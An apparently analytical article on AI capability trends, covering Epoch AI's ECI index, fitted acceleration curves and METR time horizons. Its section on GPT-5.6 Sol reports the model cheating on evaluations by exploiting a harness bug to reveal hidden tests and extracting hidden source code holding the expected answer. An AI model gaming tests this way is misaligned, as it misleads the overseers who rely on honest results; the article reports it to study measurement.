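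The low average rate of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 combines a nearly flat first half with a fast second half. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored only 2.6 points higher. The other 21 points came in the 15 months before GPT-5, at about 17 points a year, which is faster than either Claude generation in the table. Curves fitted to many models are needed to tell whether this reflects a lasting change in the trend.

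Claude's estimated gain from Opus 4 to Opus 5 is larger than its gain from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4, but the intervals are too wide to show that Anthropic sped up. If the errors are independent, the earlier gain could be anywhere from 13 to 21 points and the later one from 16 to 22.

The calculation for GPT-4 to GPT-5 is simpler, because GPT-5 is an anchor and all the uncertainty is in GPT-4's score. The interval for that score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which gives 8 to 12 points a year. That would make OpenAI's average rate clearly lower than Anthropic's latest, but the comparison also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used as the start. Epoch AI puts the June 2023 update of GPT-4 at 121.9, more than 4 points below the original. The update may have been worse, or the two versions may have results on different tests. Counting from the update raises OpenAI's rate from 9.9 to about 13 points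 a year, almost the same as the others.

DeepSeek's figures may overstate how capable its models are. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

### Why the values change

A model's ECI can change after its release even if nobody tests it again. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index is fitted to all the data at once, so a new model or benchmark can shift the estimates for old ones. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, ProPakistani reported 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September their scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7, but the gap between them had hardly changed.

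Models with close scores can also change places. Claude Opus 4 was slightly behind o1 and o3-mini in the 2025 paper, but in the September 2026 table it is ahead of them by 0.4 and 1.5 points, respectively. Some of the change may be due to different test settings, because the paper gave Opus 4 a fixed reasoning budget, while the index takes the best result from any setting. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are even closer in the September table, at 153.1 and 153.3, with intervals that almost coincide. Very little new data could reverse their order, so their ranking should not count as evidence of a step in either direction.

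The anchors may also change, since Epoch AI says it may revisit them as new models and benchmarks come in. Gains between generations should therefore be calculated from a single edition of the table, just as Intelligence Index gains should be calculated from a single version.

### One number for uneven skills

Models with the same ECI can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found a second pattern besides general ability, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he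 called "Claudiness".

Instead of a single number, Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) gives each model scores on 18 dimensions, including attention, spatial reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by how much of each ability they require, from level 0 to level 5 and above. A model's score on a dimension is roughly the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly, provided the questions demand no higher level on any other dimension. On most knowledge dimensions, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study. These scores have a concrete meaning, and adding another model doesn't change them.

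ADeLe also gives a reason to expect skills to improve at different times. Knowledge depends mainly on a model's size, while logical reasoning, abstraction and social understanding benefit more from training to reason at length. A larger model and a reasoning model could therefore make the same gain in ECI by improving different skills.

The 18 dimensions mostly agree with the single number on steadiness, though. Across 21 models, the best scores rise in nearly straight lines over time in almost every group of skills. This only mildly supports steady progress, because the questions are all text, none is rated above level 5, and the data include no Claude models. A straight line fitted to so few points could also miss a change of slope.

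*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores four skills separately: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single index does. It also includes people, whose results show why one scale can fail. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

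Estimating four skills takes far more data than estimating one, and only 6% of this grid has scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. The researchers therefore assumed that each new release in a family tends to be better than the last, and more so after a longer gap. This assumption is sensible when data are scarce, but it builds some steady progress into the estimates, so they aren't independent evidence that generations improve steadily.

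Alongside its general index, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematical tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. These indices can reveal a one-off jump in mathematics, or a model family that is unusually good at it. But they can't show whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in software engineering over several years, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

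### Whether equal steps are really equal

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear and says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The data can't support a claim that strong. IQ has the same problem. Psychologists constructed the scale so that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145, but nobody has shown that both involve the same increase in intelligence.

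The distances between models depend on the assumed curve. The ECI assumes an S-shaped curve for every benchmark, with only its position and steepness varying. If the shape could also vary between benchmarks, the benchmark scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

Epoch AI accepts part of this objection, saying that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, may not rise in proportion to ECI. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 should correspond to a 27-fold increase, and the measured increase was 25-fold. The same improvement is therefore linear in ECI points and exponential in hours. Neither is the natural unit for capability in general, so whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the unit.

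The choice of unit affects gradual trends more than sudden jumps. Converting points to hours can turn a long straight line into a curve, but it can't easily create a break at one release. That would require the scale to change abruptly at that level of ability, which could happen if the tests changed there.

### Tests written in response to the models

In 2024, researchers began to publish many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. As usual, they wanted tasks that current models failed, and these tasks also suited the new reasoning models. As these benchmarks make up more of an index, "general ability" increasingly means ability at their tasks. A model that excels at them then rises both because it is better and because the index gives more weight to what it does well.

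Benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which is consistent with this account. The joint fit allows for steepness, so in principle it can separate better models from more sensitive tests, but only if the curves have the shape it assumes. If they don't, some of the faster progress since 2024 could come from the tests. This is possible but not demonstrated, since better reasoning models and steeper reasoning tests arrived at about the same time.

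Epoch AI reduces bias from selective reporting by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favourable to the developer. This does not correct for bias in which tests exist. Epoch AI also looks for benchmarks that are not yet saturated, so its pool keeps shifting towards those that currently separate the leading models. It warns that performance may not have improved at the same speed on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because these tasks are harder to use in reinforcement learning.

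Old and new models also have few tests in common. Developers rarely run the latest models on tests such as OpenBookQA, and early models would score close to zero on FrontierMath. The comparison therefore depends on models from the years in between, and any error in placing them on the scale carries over to the estimated gap between old and new models. Testing more models of middling ability on both kinds of test would improve the comparison more than running a few current models on the old tests, where most would score near the maximum.

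### Jumps that an average can hide

Even a perfectly reliable index could miss a jump in a single skill. Suppose a model improves by the equivalent of 40 ECI points in one skill that accounts for a twentieth of the evidence, and in nothing else. Its ECI would rise by only about 2 points, which is less than the usual uncertainty. If different skills jump at different times, their average can still follow a nearly straight line. A smooth index is therefore good evidence against a jump in most skills at once, but weak evidence about any one of them.

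The weights also depend on how researchers divide up their tests. Ho and colleagues used one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions. They would prefer to use answers to individual questions, but these are not available for many benchmarks.

Epoch AI's general pool of benchmarks contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model could become far better at breaking into computer systems with hardly any change in its ECI. To measure this skill, Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks and fit a separate Cyber ECI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a Cyber ECI score but no general ECI score.

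## Curves fitted to the combined indices

Epoch AI has plotted models' ECI values against their release dates three times to look for a bend or a break in the trend, with newer data and a different method each time. ECI units are arbitrary, so a slope means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

### One line with a bend

The earliest analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Of these, 17 had the highest ECI so far when they came out, and Epoch AI compared two ways of drawing a trend through those 17. One was a straight line. The other was a line with a single bend, or hinge:

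y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − T)

T is the breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes from b to b + c. The two segments must meet at T, so the formula can represent a change in slope but not a jump.

Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for T, found the best-fitting line for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. (The headline figure of 90% faster is this ratio, 1.85, rounded up.)

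A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. Two standard measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, add a penalty for this:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the total squared error, and k is the number of adjustable values, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one. A lower AIC or BIC is better. With 17 points, each extra adjustable value adds 2 to the AIC and 2.8 to the BIC.

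| | Straight line | Line with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 237 | 138 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The bend scores better than the straight line on both the AIC and the BIC. Epoch AI converts the differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 from the AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from the BIC. With that Bayes factor, someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give the bend about 85%, and someone who had given it 20% would now give it 59%. The AIC tends to favour complicated formulas in small samples, and the usual correction reduces its evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4.

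To see how much depends on individual models, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, with repeats allowed. The fit with a bend had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date. So there is fairly good evidence for a bend of some size, but its date could be off by a year. The date is uncertain partly because of the long lead that Epoch AI found for GPT-4. Only Claude 3 Opus set a new record in the 13 months between GPT-4's release and the estimated bend, which leaves little data for dating the change.

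### Eight curves on four measures

The comparison left out smooth acceleration, which could look much like a bend. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves:

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Jump, change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | Straight segments | Change of slope |
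| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rate rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

It fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

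Epoch AI compared the curves by how well each predicted the scores of models released after the data it was fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024, measured the errors on later models, then added the next model and repeated the process. This test is a better guide for forecasters than the fit to past data, because a curve that bends to follow noise usually does badly on it. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months following the fitted data.

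Frequent releases could make progress look faster than it was, so Epoch AI also ran the comparison on daily values, including a version with straight lines between successive records. Its main conclusions held in every version.

Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best fit to the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. In these fits, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, but several of the smooth curves fit almost as well. Epoch AI tested whether the best-fitting curve would change if it dropped a single model or a tenth of the days, and concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

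The procedure can't correct for hindsight either. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from the others in 2026, when the importance of reasoning was already clear. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for a type of model that nobody had released. The mathematics index also used FrontierMath questions from before the June 2026 correction, so that part of the analysis should be repeated with the corrected questions.

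A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in slope. Still, WeirdML tests programming, so the straight line is a reason to doubt that, even within programming, progress sped up for every kind of task.

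### Separate lines for reasoning and other models

In September 2026, Epoch AI kept the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models and fitted a line to each group's latest ECI values. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. It covers the 13 models that beat every earlier reasoning model, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year and covers 10 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

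Epoch AI sorted the models by hand, counting everything up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning except for seven named models, and everything after that as reasoning. This mislabels some later models, such as GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 never set a record, so it doesn't affect either line. It matters more that the rule leaves later models out of the non-reasoning line. In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 without long reasoning that scored 139.0, about a point above the non-reasoning line extended to that date. Including such models might have made the line slightly steeper.

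The gap between the two lines on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, gives an estimate of the jump. The reasoning line is at 137.3 on that date and the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6. The difference is 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years of progress at the old rate, which would be a jump of 64 points. That is far more than the 37 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra.

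Half of the models on the non-reasoning line came out after o1-mini, so this estimate uses data from after its release. AI Impacts' formula uses only the earlier trend. o1-mini scored 136.6, and the previous record was 130.0, set 84 days earlier by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3 points a year, which would make o1-mini two years early. But most of that rise came after Claude 3 Opus, at about 11 points a year, which would make o1-mini only four months early. The size of the jump is therefore quite uncertain, but no reasonable earlier rate brings it near ten years.

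The steeper slope has since had a much larger effect than the jump. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the non-reasoning line. The jump accounts for 4.7 of those points, and the steeper slope for the other 13.5.

### Predictions for later models

Epoch AI downloaded the data for this analysis on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The last model on the reasoning line was Claude Fable 5, from June, so GPT-6 Astra is a fair test of the line. The line gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI calculated this interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and allowing for the usual scatter of models around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is 1.7 points above the line and about six weeks ahead of it.

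However, a new record could easily fall within the interval. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 162.5, so no new record could have been below 162.0, and only a score above 170.8 would have contradicted the line.

The record had also fallen behind the line by then. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the leading releases of July, were each about two points below the line and set no record. In late August the line stood at 165.0 and the record was still 162.5, which could have looked like a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra then beat the record by 4.5 points. Most of that gain made up for twelve weeks without a new record, and the model was only about a month early by AI Impacts' formula. GPT-5, which many commentators found disappointing, had been within 0.1 points of the line.

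A harder test is to extend the curves from the earliest analysis beyond its last record, which dates from November 2025. The next table extends three curves, each fitted by least squares to the 17 scores that Epoch AI published. The actual values come from later editions of the index, in which older scores have changed slightly.

| Release | Model | Straight line | Line with a bend | Quadratic | Actual ECI |
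|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 151.5 | 155.3 | 154.9 | 155.1 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 153.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 | 156.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 154.0 | 158.8 | 158.8 | 158.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.1 | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 159.5 | 166.5 | 167.6 | 167 |

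The line with a bend is never off by more than 1.5 points, even nine months ahead. The straight line is too low every time, and by September it is 7.5 points too low. This is better evidence of faster progress than the AIC and BIC, because the curves were fitted without the models in the table.

However, the quadratic fits just as well as the bend. Its rate of progress climbs steadily from 2021 onwards, with no breakpoint and no special role for reasoning models. In September 2026 the two curves were about a point apart, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. By January 2029 they would be 15 points apart, or roughly a year of progress. We can therefore tell from the ECI that progress sped up, but not yet whether it is still speeding up.

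Models released in November 2026 can also test the reasoning line. For 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra according to IBTimes UK, the line gives 168.2, with an interval of roughly 165 to 174. A model released that day would have to beat GPT-6 Astra, released only eleven weeks earlier, by more than 7 points to score above the interval.

Launch results can't substitute for an ECI score, because the number of ECI points a gain is worth depends on how steeply that test's scores rise with capability. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, compared with 56.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, where the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%.

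### Doubts about the change of slope

All these fits use very few points, and the points are not fully independent. The 17 records include both o3 and o3-pro, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The models in each pair are closely related and were released two months apart. Record scores can only rise, so almost any rising curve will seem to fit them well. The straight line already explains 94% of the variation in the 17 scores, and adding the bend raises this to 96.5%. The accurate predictions for 2026 partly reduce these concerns, but six more records are still a small sample.

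If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the date of the bend is strange. The best estimate is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and even the end of the 90% interval, in August 2024, is before that release.

The method itself could explain this. A line whose segments have to meet can't jump, so if the real trend jumped in September 2024, the best-fitting bend would come earlier to allow for the rise. The two lines from September 2026 show this effect. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini. The exact date of the bend also makes little difference to the fit. The squared error for the 17 points is 159 with the bend fixed at 12 September 2024, compared with 138 for the best-fitting bend and 237 for a straight line.

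One of the 17 points may have the wrong date. The earliest analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 in May 2024. The newer table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the earlier entry probably pairs the later model's score with the May release date. Correcting this moves the bend by only a few weeks, so it does not explain the bend's early date.

Progress also sped up among models without long reasoning, which is harder to explain. In the newer table, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then by 11 points the following year, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year hides this difference. Measured from Claude 3 Opus onwards, non-reasoning models improved by 11 points a year and reasoning models by 14, a ratio of only 1.3. On that reading, something sped up progress in early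 2024, and reasoning models then added a jump and a smaller change of slope.

The apparent acceleration depends heavily on GPT-4, which The Decoder calls an outlier at launch. A trend that starts with an unusually good model will look slow at first, as rivals catch up, and then seem to accelerate. Earlier results make the acceleration look even less like a single change. From DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose from 104.0 to 125.8, or about 17 points a year. Progress may have been fast, then nearly flat for a year, and then fast again. If so, the rate of 8.3 points a year before the bend doesn't describe either the fast periods or the flat one well.

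The scores from 2021 and 2022 are too uncertain to settle this. Gopher's 90% interval, for example, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023, but then the series starts with GPT-4, and the problem of the outlier remains. The flat year seems real, since it also appears in the newer table, but it is doubtful that it should be treated as the normal rate of progress before reasoning models.

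The choice of tests is another limitation, as Epoch AI also points out. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have worked to improve their models, so the curves describe the skills that developers could train most easily.

### What changed in 2024

Developers increased reinforcement learning, the length of reasoning and computation per answer within the same few months of 2024. They may also have improved their training data or used more computing power in training, as they do with most generations.

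A trend line can't separate these causes, because nearly all of them occur in the same models. If every model with more reinforcement learning also reasons at greater length, any curve that fits one explanation will fit the other. The ECI makes this harder by using each model's best result at any effort setting, so extra computation per answer raises the score just as better training does.

Pairs of related models can give some idea of what reasoning adds. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scored 139.7 less than a month later. The gain of 6.6 points equals about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate, yet Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18% more training computation in total than V3. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3 on the same day, and the one with long reasoning scored 5.7 points higher.

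Both gains are close to the 4.7-point jump between the two lines, which supports the view that reasoning caused the jump. Reasoning didn't help every model as much. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from January 2025, scored only a point higher than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash from the month before, though the intervals for both are wide.

These pairs still combine reinforcement learning with longer reasoning. Separating their effects would require testing one model at several fixed reasoning lengths, and comparing models with different amounts of reinforcement learning at the same reasoning length. The picture puzzles discussed earlier come close to the second comparison, since o3 at low effort beat o1 at any setting. Better training must have contributed to that result, although OpenAI may have changed more than the reinforcement learning.

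The pairs also provide little evidence about the steeper slope, which has mattered more than the jump. A developer adds reasoning to a model only once, so continued gains need a cause that keeps growing. Reinforcement learning is a plausible one. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it used about 10% as much computation as initial training in o3, and between 10% and 100% as much in Grok 4, which xAI released three months later. While reinforcement learning is a small share of the computation, a developer can multiply it several times without making the whole training run much more expensive. Once it makes up most of the cost, it can grow only as fast as the total budget, and the slope could then fall back. The records up to September 2026 show no sign of this.

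## Time horizons: measuring models by the length of human tasks

METR expresses its time horizon in minutes and hours of skilled human work, a more familiar unit than points on the ECI, which have no meaning outside that index. The horizon is still easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a skilled person, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the figure doesn't cover all intellectual work. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

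### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

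Each model attempts every task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are parameters fitted to each model. The formula is close to the one behind the ECI, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. METR (2026) explains that it fits each model separately, so a new release can't change an older model's horizon, though it can change an older model's ECI value.

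A model has a 50% chance on a task of length h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 70% on three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

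Results on individual tasks are less regular than the curve. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and the choice of start date

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. On such a chart, a straight line means that the horizon doubles in a fixed time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate:

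doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

In the table METR (2026) published in January, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, over the 986 days between their releases, so the horizon doubled about every 151 days.

GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Starting from that model leaves the number of doublings almost unchanged but shortens the period to 749 days, which gives a doubling time of 116 days. The difference comes from the eight months after GPT-4, when the horizon hardly changed. That flat period also affects the change of slope in the ECI.

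METR's fits use more models than this, and they also depend on where the series starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row matches the paper that introduced the method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and added that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. Forecasts differ widely depending on the rate: starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon a year later would be 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 hours at the middle one and 92 hours at the fastest.

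Steady exponential growth would give roughly the same doubling time from any start date, so the shorter times for later periods are evidence that growth sped up. The 89-day figure is the least certain, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. For the period from 2023, the 95% confidence interval is 107 to 161 days.

The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the dates. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made growth look faster, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the trend from 2019 still uses their old estimates.

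### Releases from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table shows some of the leading models for which METR has published estimates on the new suite. It leaves out several others, including GPT-5.2, which METR added in February 2026. All values except the last predate METR's March 2026 correction.

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
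| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

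AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity works here too if the steps are counted in doublings:

days early = doublings since the previous model in the table × doubling time − days between the two releases

Against a trend that doubles every 131 days, o3 was 82 days early, GPT-5 was five days late and Claude Opus 4.5 was a month late. Claude Opus 4.6 was 80 days early, or up to four months early if the correction lowered its predecessor's value by the full 20%. None of these gaps is close to a ten-year discontinuity. GPT-5 was also almost exactly on the trend line on the ECI.

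METR similarly called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, an on-trend improvement. It estimated the model's horizon on the old suite at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

The uncertainty intervals on time horizons are too wide to rule out smaller jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the model's horizon literally. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate, so a jump worth half a year of progress could easily go undetected. The uncertainty about which of two models is better is smaller than the intervals suggest, because both models attempted the same tasks.

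METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Sixteen hours is only 0.4 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6, a gain that would take less than two months on the 131-day doubling trend. The lower limit is therefore compatible with steady growth, but a much larger step would also have been reported as "16 hours or more".

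### How reliable the hours are

Until March 2026, a modelling mistake in METR's program penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the growth between them. Correcting the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A cut of that size has little effect on a long trend. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% lower, the doubling time from GPT-4 would be 159 days instead of 151, because a 20% cut removes only a third of a doubling.

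The S-shaped curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model's results improve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves changed the model's horizon by a factor of up to about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks used the same slope for every model.

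Long tasks are scarce as well. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the old one, but METR has human completion times for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR thinks about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. Many of the longest estimates are probably too high, which would make the best models' horizons too long. One correction for this noise lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60% for the leading models.

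A few tasks can also determine whether a release looks early. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it roughly on the trend line instead of 80 days early. Almost all of the difference comes from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while Claude Opus 4.5 always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the improvement may well be real.

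Most of these errors matter much less for the doubling time than for the horizons. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, and the line would move up without becoming steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

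ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have doubled faster than the line shows. The available data can't be used to test for this bias.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

A model's horizon also depends on which successes METR counts. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model packaged an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

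METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest and lowest values differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate. If growth had continued from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a leading model in late June would have had a horizon of about 25 hours at the 131-day rate, or 36 hours at the 89-day rate. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks like a step backwards, a moderate jump or a very large one, depending on the scoring rule.

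Each scoring rule has its own bias. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The ECI supports this, since the model was about two points below the line for reasoning models. The horizon of over 270 hours is therefore not good evidence of a jump.

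Differences in cheating rates make it harder to compare generations. Under METR's standard rule, a developer could raise its next model's horizon by training it to cheat less, even if the model were no better at the work. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, which makes cheating hard to correct for.

### Exponential, faster than exponential or S-shaped

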